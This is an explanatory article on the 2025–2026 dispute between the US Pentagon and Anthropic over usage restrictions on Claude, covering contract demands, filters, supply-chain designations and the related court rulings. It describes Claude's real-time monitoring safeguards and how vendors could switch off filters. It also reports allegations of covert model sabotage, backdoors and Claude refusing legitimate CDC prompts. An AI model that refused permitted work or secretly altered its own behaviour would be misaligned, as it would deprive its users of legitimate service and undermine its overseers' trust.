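# How governments press AI companies to drop limits on the use of their models

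## What are use restrictions, and how can a state press a vendor to drop them?

A use restriction is any limit that a vendor sets on what customers may do with its AI model, whether by contract, published policy, training or filter. Companies that develop large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each publish a usage policy that lists forbidden uses and binds customers through the contract. They also build some limits into the model or the service around it.

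A state agency that buys access to an AI model is in most respects an ordinary customer. It signs a contract, directly or through a supplier, and the vendor's usage policy comes with it. But the state also writes the laws the vendor operates under, grants its licences and decides which firms may work on public contracts. When an agency wants a use that the policy forbids and the vendor refuses, the state can use these powers to put pressure on the vendor.

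The case with the fullest public record comes from the United States. In late 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War) asked Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to allow every lawful use of them. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, and in February and March 2026 the government moved to cut the company off from federal work. Anthropic sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in its favor in August. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how Anthropic's restrictions operate.

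### Where a limit can sit

A vendor can limit a use through the contract, the model's training, software that monitors the model as it runs, or control of the computers it runs on. Suppose an analyst loads the location records of a million phones and asks a model to work out where each owner sleeps. A contract clause makes the request a breach, but the model will still answer, and the vendor learns of it only if someone reports it. A model trained to refuse such requests will probably decline, though training doesn't guarantee it. A live filter, a separate program that scores prompts and answers as they pass, can stop the exchange or alert the vendor's staff. A vendor that runs the model on its own machines can also close the analyst's account.

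The California court described three protections on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, which researchers call alignment. It runs safeguards that detect, in real time, activity it considers harmful and sometimes intervene. It also requires users to accept a usage policy that prohibits applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready".

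Claude Gov, the group of models that the Pentagon has used through Anthropic's partner platforms since March 2025, has only some of the usual safeguards. Its monitoring safeguard records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the safeguard cannot affect what the model does. The usage policy is also looser. By January 2026, the version that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection, but it had kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout.

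Anthropic has no control over where the model runs. Its role in deployment ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. It cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A deployed model also does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before it goes into use. The court called the policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude.

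These facts come largely from sworn declarations by Anthropic's own staff, which would ordinarily call for some caution. But the government offered no evidence against them, and by the summer it had stopped defending its earlier claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation.

Trained behaviour is harder to check than a contract clause, because a customer can find out what a model refuses only by testing it. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public-health agency, because the agency was using a general commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the California court found no evidence that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the fix. For classified work, the company adapted the model beforehand. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector,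 swore that it had fine-tuned Claude Sonnet (trained it further for a particular purpose) to match the classified environment, according to a summary of his testimony in *Anthropic vs DoW 6: The Court Rules*.

Judges have disagreed about how much this layer matters. In September 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld one of the Pentagon's two formal findings that Anthropic endangers its supply chain. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company cannot alter a deployed model. The evidence included Claude's refusals at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, interprets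 the majority as finding it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates to it (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

The California court had considered much the same risk and found that it was not specific to Anthropic, since many defence software vendors could try to slip an unwanted function into an update. That objection is strong because every model reflects its developer's training choices. The appeals court's point about training, taken by itself, would therefore apply even to a vendor that had accepted all of the Pentagon's contract terms.

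### What a state can ask for

A state that wants a restriction dropped can ask the vendor to accept new contract terms, remove filters or retrain the model. These requests are very different, but public argument about "dropping the guardrails" tends to treat them as the same.

The Pentagon wanted its contract with Anthropic to include an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, regardless of the vendor's policy. Agreeing would have changed the contract but would not have required Anthropic to alter the deployed model, because Anthropic could neither see nor stop a forbidden use on the Pentagon's systems. With the restrictions in place, an official who used Claude to surveil the American public would breach the agreement, and Anthropic would have grounds to object if it found out. Without them, the only limits would be those in general law,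 and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance.

A vendor can loosen or switch off a filter without changing the model, because the filter is a separate program. The engineering work is often modest. Claude Gov had no filter capable of blocking anything, so a demand to remove filters would have had little effect there. On the commercial service, both filters and trained refusals may prevent a customer from getting an answer.

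Retraining a model requires much more of a vendor than agreeing to a new contract clause, which only takes a signature. The vendor has to use staff and computing time to produce a new model and then repeat the testing, with no certainty that the model will behave as intended. It also has to build something it objects to.

Once the case reached court, the Pentagon's reasoning moved towards how Claude is trained, although nothing in the August judgment suggests that it had asked Anthropic to retrain the model. Government lawyers argued that, whatever the Pentagon's contractual rights, Anthropic might secretly alter the model's behaviour in advance to suit its own moral and policy judgments. The California court read this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the penalties by accepting the Pentagon's terms on the day of the deadline. A vendor deciding whether to give way therefore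 has to consider that accepting new contract terms does not resolve a complaint about training.

### How a state can press

The mildest way for a state to press a vendor is to decline to buy from it. Any customer can do this, but few spend as much as a state. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, for example, was worth up to $200 million over two years. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the company that he had many other vendors to choose from and that none of them had raised the same concerns.

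A state penalises a vendor when it imposes a further loss on it for refusing. It may bar the company from working with agencies not involved in the dispute, label it a security risk, or order third parties to stop dealing with it (a secondary boycott). On 27 February President Donald Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The estimate comes from a litigant, but even a fraction of it would far exceed the value of the Pentagon contract.

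A vendor can accept a penalty and keep its restriction, but compulsion makes refusal unlawful, so the vendor must serve the customer without the restriction. Hegseth raised this possibility too at the February meeting, when he warned that the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put defence orders first and direct the allocation of goods and services. The California court noted that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treats Anthropic as essential to national security and the other treats it as a danger. It is also unclear whether Hegseth's reference to services "without the restrictions" meant the same Claude Gov under a different contract or a model that Anthropic would have to change.

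Officials can also press a vendor informally, without an order or a statute. They can set a deadline in a meeting, complain to reporters or praise a more obliging competitor. American lawyers call this jawboning. Until Trump issued his directive on 27 February, about an hour before the Pentagon's deadline, Anthropic had received threats but nothing it could appeal. In the directive, Trump made another informal threat. Without citing any law, he promised "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful while agencies phased out its products.

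Such pressure often leaves little trace, so the public record probably understates it. It can also affect companies that no official has contacted. After the Pentagon's threats, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that blacklisting Anthropic would show many other companies what the government was willing to do to force changes in their products. Trade associations of government contractors later told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. This lends her prediction some support but doesn't show that any company changed a policy as a result.

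### Ending a contract and punishing a company

Much of the legal argument concerns the difference between declining to buy from a vendor and penalising it. Neither side in the California case disputed that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help remove Claude from its systems if it preferred another. When Judge Rita Lin first halted the government's measures in March 2026, she wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was concerned about the chain of command, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Her order left the Pentagon free to switch providers within the ordinary rules, as CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* also reported. The August judgment preserved that freedom.

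American constitutional law treats the government more leniently when it acts as an employer or a buyer than when it acts as a sovereign, using powers that no private customer has. If the government dismisses an employee or ends a contract because of something the other party said, courts balance its interest in getting the work done against the speaker's rights. This is the *Pickering* test, named after a 1968 Supreme Court case. The California court held that the test did not cover the measures against Anthropic, because they extended to agencies and private dealings unconnected to the disputed contract. They also made a public example of the company, which works by deterring others. The government's counsel conceded that the test does not cover actions beyond maintaining or ending contracts. Lin added that Anthropic would have won even under the *Pickering* test.

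An order that keeps a company out of defence subcontracts is harder to classify, because it governs what the Pentagon's money buys but also affects agreements between private firms. According to Mondaq, the D.C. Circuit let such an exclusion stand and concluded that it was prompted by Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects to the California judgment. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a mission-critical system reserves control over lawful military uses.

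On that view, excluding a vendor is closer to careful purchasing than to punishment. The argument is persuasive for subcontracts on weapons or intelligence systems, where the Pentagon depends on a model that another firm has chosen, but it gives almost no support to the ban on all commercial activity, which the government's lawyers conceded had no statutory basis.

### The levers

Some of the powers a government can use to press a vendor have no obvious connection to what the vendor sells it. Export licences govern which countries and foreign nationals may receive controlled technology, and merger review governs whether one company may buy another. An official who can delay or refuse a licence or a merger can use that power to bargain over other subjects, such as how an army uses a chatbot. Compelled technical assistance, a legal duty to help the state gain access to data or systems, is more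 directly relevant because it sometimes requires a company to change its product.

In the table, Section 3252 is the Pentagon's supply-chain statute, and FASCSA is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers executive agencies generally. A dash means the lever played no part in the Anthropic dispute, though governments may have tried it elsewhere.

| Lever | Legal basis | Who decides | What the target loses | Threatened or used against an AI developer |
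|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement exclusion | Procurement | Agencies | Sales | Used |
| Supply-chain-risk designation (Section 3252) | Statute | Secretary | Subcontracts | Used |
| Supply-chain-risk designation (FASCSA) | Statute | Secretary | Subcontracts | Used |
| Secondary boycott | None | Secretary | Partners | Used |
| Defense Production Act | Statute | President | Choice | Threatened |
| Compelled technical assistance | Surveillance | Varies | Control | — |
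| Export licensing | Export | Commerce | Markets | — |
| Merger and antitrust power | Antitrust | Regulators | Deals | — |
| Informal pressure | None | Officials | Goodwill | Used |

"Used" means that officials took the step, even if a court later blocked it. The California court blocked the secondary boycott and the Section 3252 designation, but the FASCSA designation remains in force, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the FASCSA case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported on 18 November that the government had opposed the request.

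## How did procurement become a demand for "any lawful use"?

Large buyers tend to draft standard terms that their officials put into every purchase of a certain kind, and a vendor that wants the business usually signs. A vendor can ask for an exception, but the official handling the contract may have no authority to grant one. Competitors receive the same terms, so a vendor that refuses them can lose the work to one that accepts.

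On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to make "any lawful use" a term of this kind. The order appears near the end of a six-page strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), most of which is about adopting AI quickly. Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" military, with new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. One of his seven priority projects was GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give three million civilian and military staff direct access to leading models. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment".

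Under a heading against "utopian idealism", Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services, whether for a chatbot that drafts letters or a system that helps to select targets.

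The memorandum does not define "lawful" or specify who decides whether a use qualifies. The department's own lawyers would normally decide first, often about work the vendor cannot see. A vendor that signed the clause could object that a use was illegal, but not that it was unwise or that the model was bad at it.

Hegseth's order turned an existing demand into a general rule. The Pentagon had already asked Anthropic for the same thing in autumn 2025.

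### From contract to ultimatum

The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions until then, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the Pentagon had considered them a security risk. While the restrictions were in force, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company the agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later, Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, announced an agreement to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

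The dispute began during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the department, its contractors and their subcontractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

From 4 December 2025, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated by email and exchanged draft contract language. On 15 January Amodei set out his proposed limits in detail. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations. In another email, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". According to the California court, the private correspondence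 stayed respectful.

The public argument was sharper. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and he returned to the subject in a New York Times interview on 12 February. Hegseth said that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The Pentagon also claimed that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a software company that supplies the military, about the use of Claude in the raid on the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* reports that Amodei denied this. The court found, apparently about the same episode, that Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools.

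Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency, or compel supply under the Defense Production Act. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported both threats on the day of the meeting.

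A senior defence official described the second threat to Axios more broadly, as a way to force Anthropic to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs without any safeguards. Heck mentions only the supply of services, so the official may have been speaking loosely.

The Pentagon's position was weaker than the ultimatum implied. Claude was then the only model in use on its classified systems, and an official told Axios before the meeting that the department was still talking to Anthropic because "we need them and we need them now". Officials were preparing alternatives. Elon Musk's xAI had recently signed a contract for classified work, and talks with OpenAI and Google had sped up. Google, too, would have to accept "all lawful purposes" to reach a deal. Requiring the same term of possible replacements made it less likely that a rival would win the work while keeping restrictions like Anthropic's.

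Amodei publicly refused the demand on 26 February, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to it. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that AI could undermine democratic values in a narrow set of cases, and that some uses were beyond what the technology could "safely and reliably do".

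### Reliability, surveillance and the veto

Anthropic had different reasons for its two restrictions. It opposed lethal autonomous warfare because it believed that Claude could not yet do the work reliably and that mistakes could have grave consequences. This argument depends on the model's reliability, so it would weaken as models improve. The Pentagon could also answer that it tests each model before putting it into service and can judge reliability for itself. Anthropic trains the model and may know about failures that a customer's tests miss, but that would justify a warning as readily as a ban.

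Anthropic's case on surveillance depends more on law than on engineering. It warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and argued that existing statutes did not anticipate what AI makes possible. If legislators never considered a practice because it used to be impractical, an "any lawful use" clause permits it. It is fair to object that Congress should close such gaps and that a supplier has no mandate to do so, but the contract may be the only limit until Congress acts.

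The Pentagon's main argument was about who should have authority over military operations. In his post of 27 February, Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's true aim was "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said his department must have full access to the company's models for every lawful purpose. On this view, it does not matter whether the restrictions are sensible, because the people accountable for military decisions are elected officials and the commanders under them, not a company's executives.

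The best evidence for the veto claim is a sworn declaration by Michael. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. The California court treated this as an offer to make the policy more flexible, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. Both descriptions may be accurate. An officer who had to call Anthropic during an operation would need its permission to stay within the contract, but could still use the model without it.

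Amodei also told Hegseth that the restrictions had never prevented the Pentagon from doing its work, Axios reported. If so, the military had little immediate need to remove them. Anthropic also could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it could not show that the restrictions had prevented anything. The disagreement was mostly about future uses and who would have the final say over them.

### The president's directive

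At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, Trump posted his order on Truth Social, his social media platform. He accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". He ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately and said the government would not do business with it again. Agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and the ban on contractors' dealings with the company.

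Agencies complied quickly. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its service for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude the same day. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model. Within about a week, the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs had also cut off access, and the National Nuclear Security Administration had issued stop-work orders. Anthropic said under oath that, apart from the argument over restrictions, its government customers had given it only positive feedback about Claude's performance.

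Meanwhile, Michael kept negotiating. On 4 March, after reading Anthropic's latest draft, he wrote, "I think we are very close here," and attached what appears to be new contract language. The California court took this as evidence that the government wanted to punish Anthropic publicly and would then have quietly made a deal. The email also suggests that the January memorandum left negotiators some room, because Anthropic had not dropped the two restrictions.

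The court suspended the directive on 26 March. By about mid-April, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, according to news reports the court cited. In August, the court ruled that the directive was unlawful retaliation for the company's speech.

### The civilian contract clause

On 6 March, a week after the break, GSA published a draft clause that would have brought a similar demand into civilian contracts. The draft is dated February 2026, so GSA may have begun work on it before the break. GSA manages the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of approved suppliers that federal, state and local bodies can order from. It added Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the schedule in August 2025, as FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reported.

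Under GSA's draft clause *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the contractor would have granted the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" throughout the contract. The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a vendor's discretionary policies, according to the draft. The clause would have overridden any conflicting vendor terms.

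The draft would have affected developers that had no government contract, because it made each contractor responsible for any company whose AI it used. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause*, a legal commentary, gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm relies on a model from a larger developer, whose click-through terms it cannot negotiate. To keep its contract, the firm would have had to promise the government something that only the developer could deliver. Many such firms together could put considerable pressure on a developer that had never dealt with GSA.

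Companies on the schedule would have had 60 days to accept the terms or lose access to it, according to a commentary on Mondaq. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, had also declared compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment", according to the same commentary. A company that billed the government while breaking the terms could therefore face a claim under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages and a penalty for each false invoice.

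The draft included two concessions. GSA wrote that the ban on refusals did not require a vendor to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. A vendor would have had to switch off a filter that enforced its policy, but could apparently have left in place any refusals trained into the model. The parties to an individual order could also agree to revise the licence section, which would have let a vendor keep a restriction if the ordering agency consented.

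After heavy criticism from industry, GSA issued a second draft. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) invited comments on it from 17 June to 3 August. Commentators gave conflicting accounts of whether it still demanded lawful use without refusals:

- Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) reported that GSA had removed the licensing requirement that barred refusals based on vendors' policies.
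- Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), from a law firm, likewise described a retreat from the licence for "any lawful Government purpose".
- PSC (2026), the Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed "a narrower license grant", which implies that some form of licence remained.
- Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) listed the "no refusals" requirement among the core obligations that had survived.

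The reports of a removal or retreat are more convincing because they identify the provision GSA changed, while the last commentary describes the obligations only in general terms.

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that it can apply before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, it applies to GSA solicitations issued from that date, and officials may add it to existing contracts. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November.

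The final clause covers less than the March draft. It applies when the government buys a product in which a large language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of that model. It generally excludes AI that a contractor uses only for its own back-office work. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warned on 28 October that, where the clause applies, contractors may be responsible even if they do not control the underlying model.

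FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* mentions neither a lawful-use licence nor a ban on refusals in its summary of the final text. The clause still overrides a vendor's policies and terms of service, but only where they conflict with it. Without a lawful-use licence, little in the clause would conflict with a vendor's ban on mass surveillance. The government can suspend its use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had fixed a performance problem. Vendors must also report within seven days any change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails, which suggests that the government does not see guardrails simply as an obstacle.

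The civilian demand probably softened in part because it went through a different procedure from the military one. GSA took two rounds of public comments and received more than 75 in the summer alone, so vendors, contractors and civil-liberties groups could object together, whereas Hegseth's memorandum was an internal order that Anthropic had to argue against in a private negotiation with a deadline.

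### "Woke AI" and the model's answers

Other procurement rules concern the answers a model gives, whatever the customer uses it for. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). GSA's March draft applied these principles to vendors by requiring their systems to be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. Each system also had to be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" that did not manipulate its responses in favour of "ideological dogmas", and the draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example.

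These rules intrude further into a vendor's work than a lawful-use clause does, because changing a model's political slant may require changing its training. The March draft did not require vendors to retrain models to prevent refusals, but its neutrality principles covered how they developed and monitored the system. The June version specifically barred vendors from introducing partisan bias through training data, fine-tuning or system prompts (standing instructions given to a model before a user's question), according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

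The March draft also made the standard open-ended by requiring vendors, when the government asked, to make commercial efforts to implement, "to the maximum extent possible", any AI directive that OMB issued during the contract. If an agency ended a contract because the vendor had breached the neutrality principles, the vendor would have been liable for reasonable decommissioning costs. The draft did not make vendors liable for those costs if they broke its ban on refusals.

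Hegseth had made both demands in the same paragraph of his January memorandum. Alongside the lawful-use clause, he banned models with ideological "tuning" and asked for benchmarks of "model objectivity" within 90 days, to serve as a primary criterion for purchases. But the two requirements are separate, since a model could give neutral answers under a contract that forbids its use for mass surveillance. When GSA added Claude to its schedule in August 2025, an official said the agency was focusing on models with "freedom from ideological bias". Six months later, Trump called Anthropic a "woke company" in a dispute about surveillance and weapons.

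GSA had dropped most of the neutrality language by September 2026. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that prioritises accuracy and objectivity when users ask for facts. They must still provide documents about the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists those principles. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law specialist at George Washington University, told Will that the changes reflected how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement was.

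GSA cannot repeal the executive order, so it still binds agencies. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, called the final clause a better balance but warned that it left "a little bit of room" for an official to try to coerce a vendor. The concern is reasonable because the clause does not define ideological content, and an agency that objects to a model's answers can suspend use of the model without first proving a breach.

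## How does a supply-chain-risk designation work?

A supply-chain-risk designation lets officials keep an AI developer out of work that other companies do for the government. If an agency simply stops using the developer's model, only that agency loses access. With a designation, the Pentagon can tell a firm it has hired to build an intelligence system, for example, not to buy a component from the designated company. It can do this even if the firm is happy with the component and the designated company has no contract with the Pentagon.

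The government could already shut out a supplier through suspension or debarment. Contractors also generally may not give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000, except for off-the-shelf goods. Officials must follow set procedures before they debar anyone, but Section 3252 lets the Pentagon skip them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California presumed that Congress left those procedures out of Section 3252 because it expected most targets to be foreign enemies with no right to due process.

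Congress wrote the original version of Section 3252 for the fiscal 2011 defence authorisation act. It worried that the global trade in information technology had exposed the Pentagon's networks to attack, and a Senate report warned of suppliers introducing counterfeit or malicious code. In instructions from 2012, the Pentagon described the likely culprits as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

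FASCSA bars agencies from excluding a company solely because it is foreign-owned, which suggests Congress expected many of the targets to be foreign. Notice & Comment, a Yale Journal on Regulation blog, calls the law "rarely used". Neither statute was an obvious fit for a contract dispute with an American company that held a Top Secret facility clearance.

### The two statutes compared

The table compares Section 3252, listed in the U.S. Code as *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, with the FASCSA power in Section 4713 of the Code's title on public contracts.

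| | Section 3252 | FASCSA (Section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Defense, Army, Navy or Air Force | Head of an executive agency |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct feared | Sabotage, malicious functions, other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, other manipulation |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology generally |
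| Advice needed first | Consultation with procurement or other relevant officials | Joint recommendation from the chief acquisition and information officers |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary; less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, plus the scope of the exclusion |
| Company's chance to reply | None required | 30 days after notice |
| Urgent cases | No separate route | Decision first, notice and reply afterwards |
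| Report to Congress | Yes | Yes |
| Court | No special court | D.C. Circuit |
| Later review | None required | Every year |

Section 3252 and FASCSA define risk in largely the same way. Both require officials to see a risk that someone will sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise interfere, in order to spy on the system or disrupt it. The California court read Section 3252 as aimed at covert acts by an adversary, not open arguments over contract terms. The D.C. Circuit held that FASCSA does not require hostile intent. According to a commentary on Mondaq, ordinary model training, safety guardrails and contractual use restrictions can therefore count as "manipulation" if they risk denying the government a function.

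That interpretation could cover many suppliers, because software licences commonly restrict what a customer may do. Congress wrote "any person" in FASCSA rather than the narrower "adversary", so it probably meant to include people who are not enemies. But that phrase defines only who can pose a risk, not what they must be likely to do. The words "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the same sentence suggest something worse than a restrictive contract.

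### Notice, secrecy and alternatives

Under FASCSA's normal procedure, the agency must tell a company when agency officials have recommended excluding it or are considering doing so. It must also share the information behind the recommendation, as far as national security and law enforcement allow. The company then has 30 days to respond with evidence and argument. The agency keeps the notice confidential until its head decides, so a company that successfully rebuts the recommendation can avoid damage to its reputation.

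If the agency head finds an urgent threat to national security, he or she can postpone the notice and decide without hearing from the company. The agency then has 60 days to carry out the exclusion. As soon as practicable after dealing with the threat, it must give the postponed notice, consider any reply and change its decision if appropriate.

Section 3252 does not require the Pentagon to notify the company in advance. The Secretary can withhold the reasons for an exclusion if he finds that disclosing them would pose a greater risk to national security than withholding them. A company excluded in this way cannot file a bid protest, the usual formal objection to how an agency awards a contract. Secrecy seems to have mattered little in Anthropic's case, since the government later filed the entire record on the court's public docket.

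Congress had weakened the internal checks in Section 3252 shortly before the dispute. Until December 2024, the Secretary needed a joint recommendation from the under secretary for acquisition and the department's chief information officer. They had to base it on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence and find a "significant" risk. Congress replaced these requirements with a duty to consult procurement or other relevant officials. It also repealed a ban on delegating the decision to more junior officials.

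The Pentagon had not changed its own regulations to match. They still required an intelligence assessment, but the assessment of Anthropic came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract with the company at the time. He said his office had taken over AI risk assessments after reorganisations in 2025, but the California court ruled that this arrangement broke the department's rules. An intelligence official could have reached the same conclusion as Michael, but would have had no stake in the negotiation.

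Both statutes also require the Secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to tell Congress which alternatives he considered. On paper, the Pentagon could have bought from another vendor, relied on its own testing before each deployment, or declined to install new versions of Claude. Hegseth discussed none of these options in his six identical notices to congressional committees. The California court found no evidence in the record that he had weighed any alternative, while the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon had adequately shown that less restrictive options were unavailable, according to Mondaq.

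### The secondary boycott

Hegseth's post of 27 February went further than a designation because it also banned contractors from doing business with Anthropic that was unrelated to defence. A shipbuilder with military contracts would have had to stop using Claude to answer customers' emails, and a cloud company with such contracts could no longer have sold Anthropic computing power.

Neither supply-chain law allows officials to order such a boycott. The closest power lets them direct a contractor to exclude a company from subcontracts under a covered government contract. It does not extend to the contractor's other customers and suppliers. The government's lawyers did not claim otherwise. They argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote because he lacked the authority to order a boycott.

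The California court rejected that argument, partly because the Pentagon could enforce the boycott without any statute by quietly denying future contracts to companies that ignored it. Hegseth had also not withdrawn the order by the time of the August judgment. When the court asked in March whether the government would agree to an injunction against the order, its counsel refused and said the department "will take action as needed".

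Contractors therefore had reason to take the post seriously. Several law firms warned clients that it might be safest to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. Companies that did business with both Anthropic and the Pentagon were violating the order for almost four weeks, until the court suspended it.

### The risk memorandum

The formal paperwork followed the announcement. Michael completed his four-page risk memorandum on Monday 2 March, the first business day after the post. On 3 March, Hegseth designated Anthropic under Section 3252 and made a separate determination under FASCSA, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

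Anthropic learned of both findings on 4 March. The Section 3252 letter gave it 30 days to appeal, but the exclusion took effect immediately. The company did not see the documents supporting that designation until after it sued on 9 March. It received the full FASCSA determination on 19 March, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026).

Michael's memorandum was the only analysis that supported the Section 3252 designation. The Pentagon also had a preliminary due-diligence report from an outside vendor, dated 26 February, but the California court found no evidence in it of the risks Michael described.

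Michael's main allegation was that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it believed the military had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned of "drift", in which the model might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He argued that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors (secret means of access).

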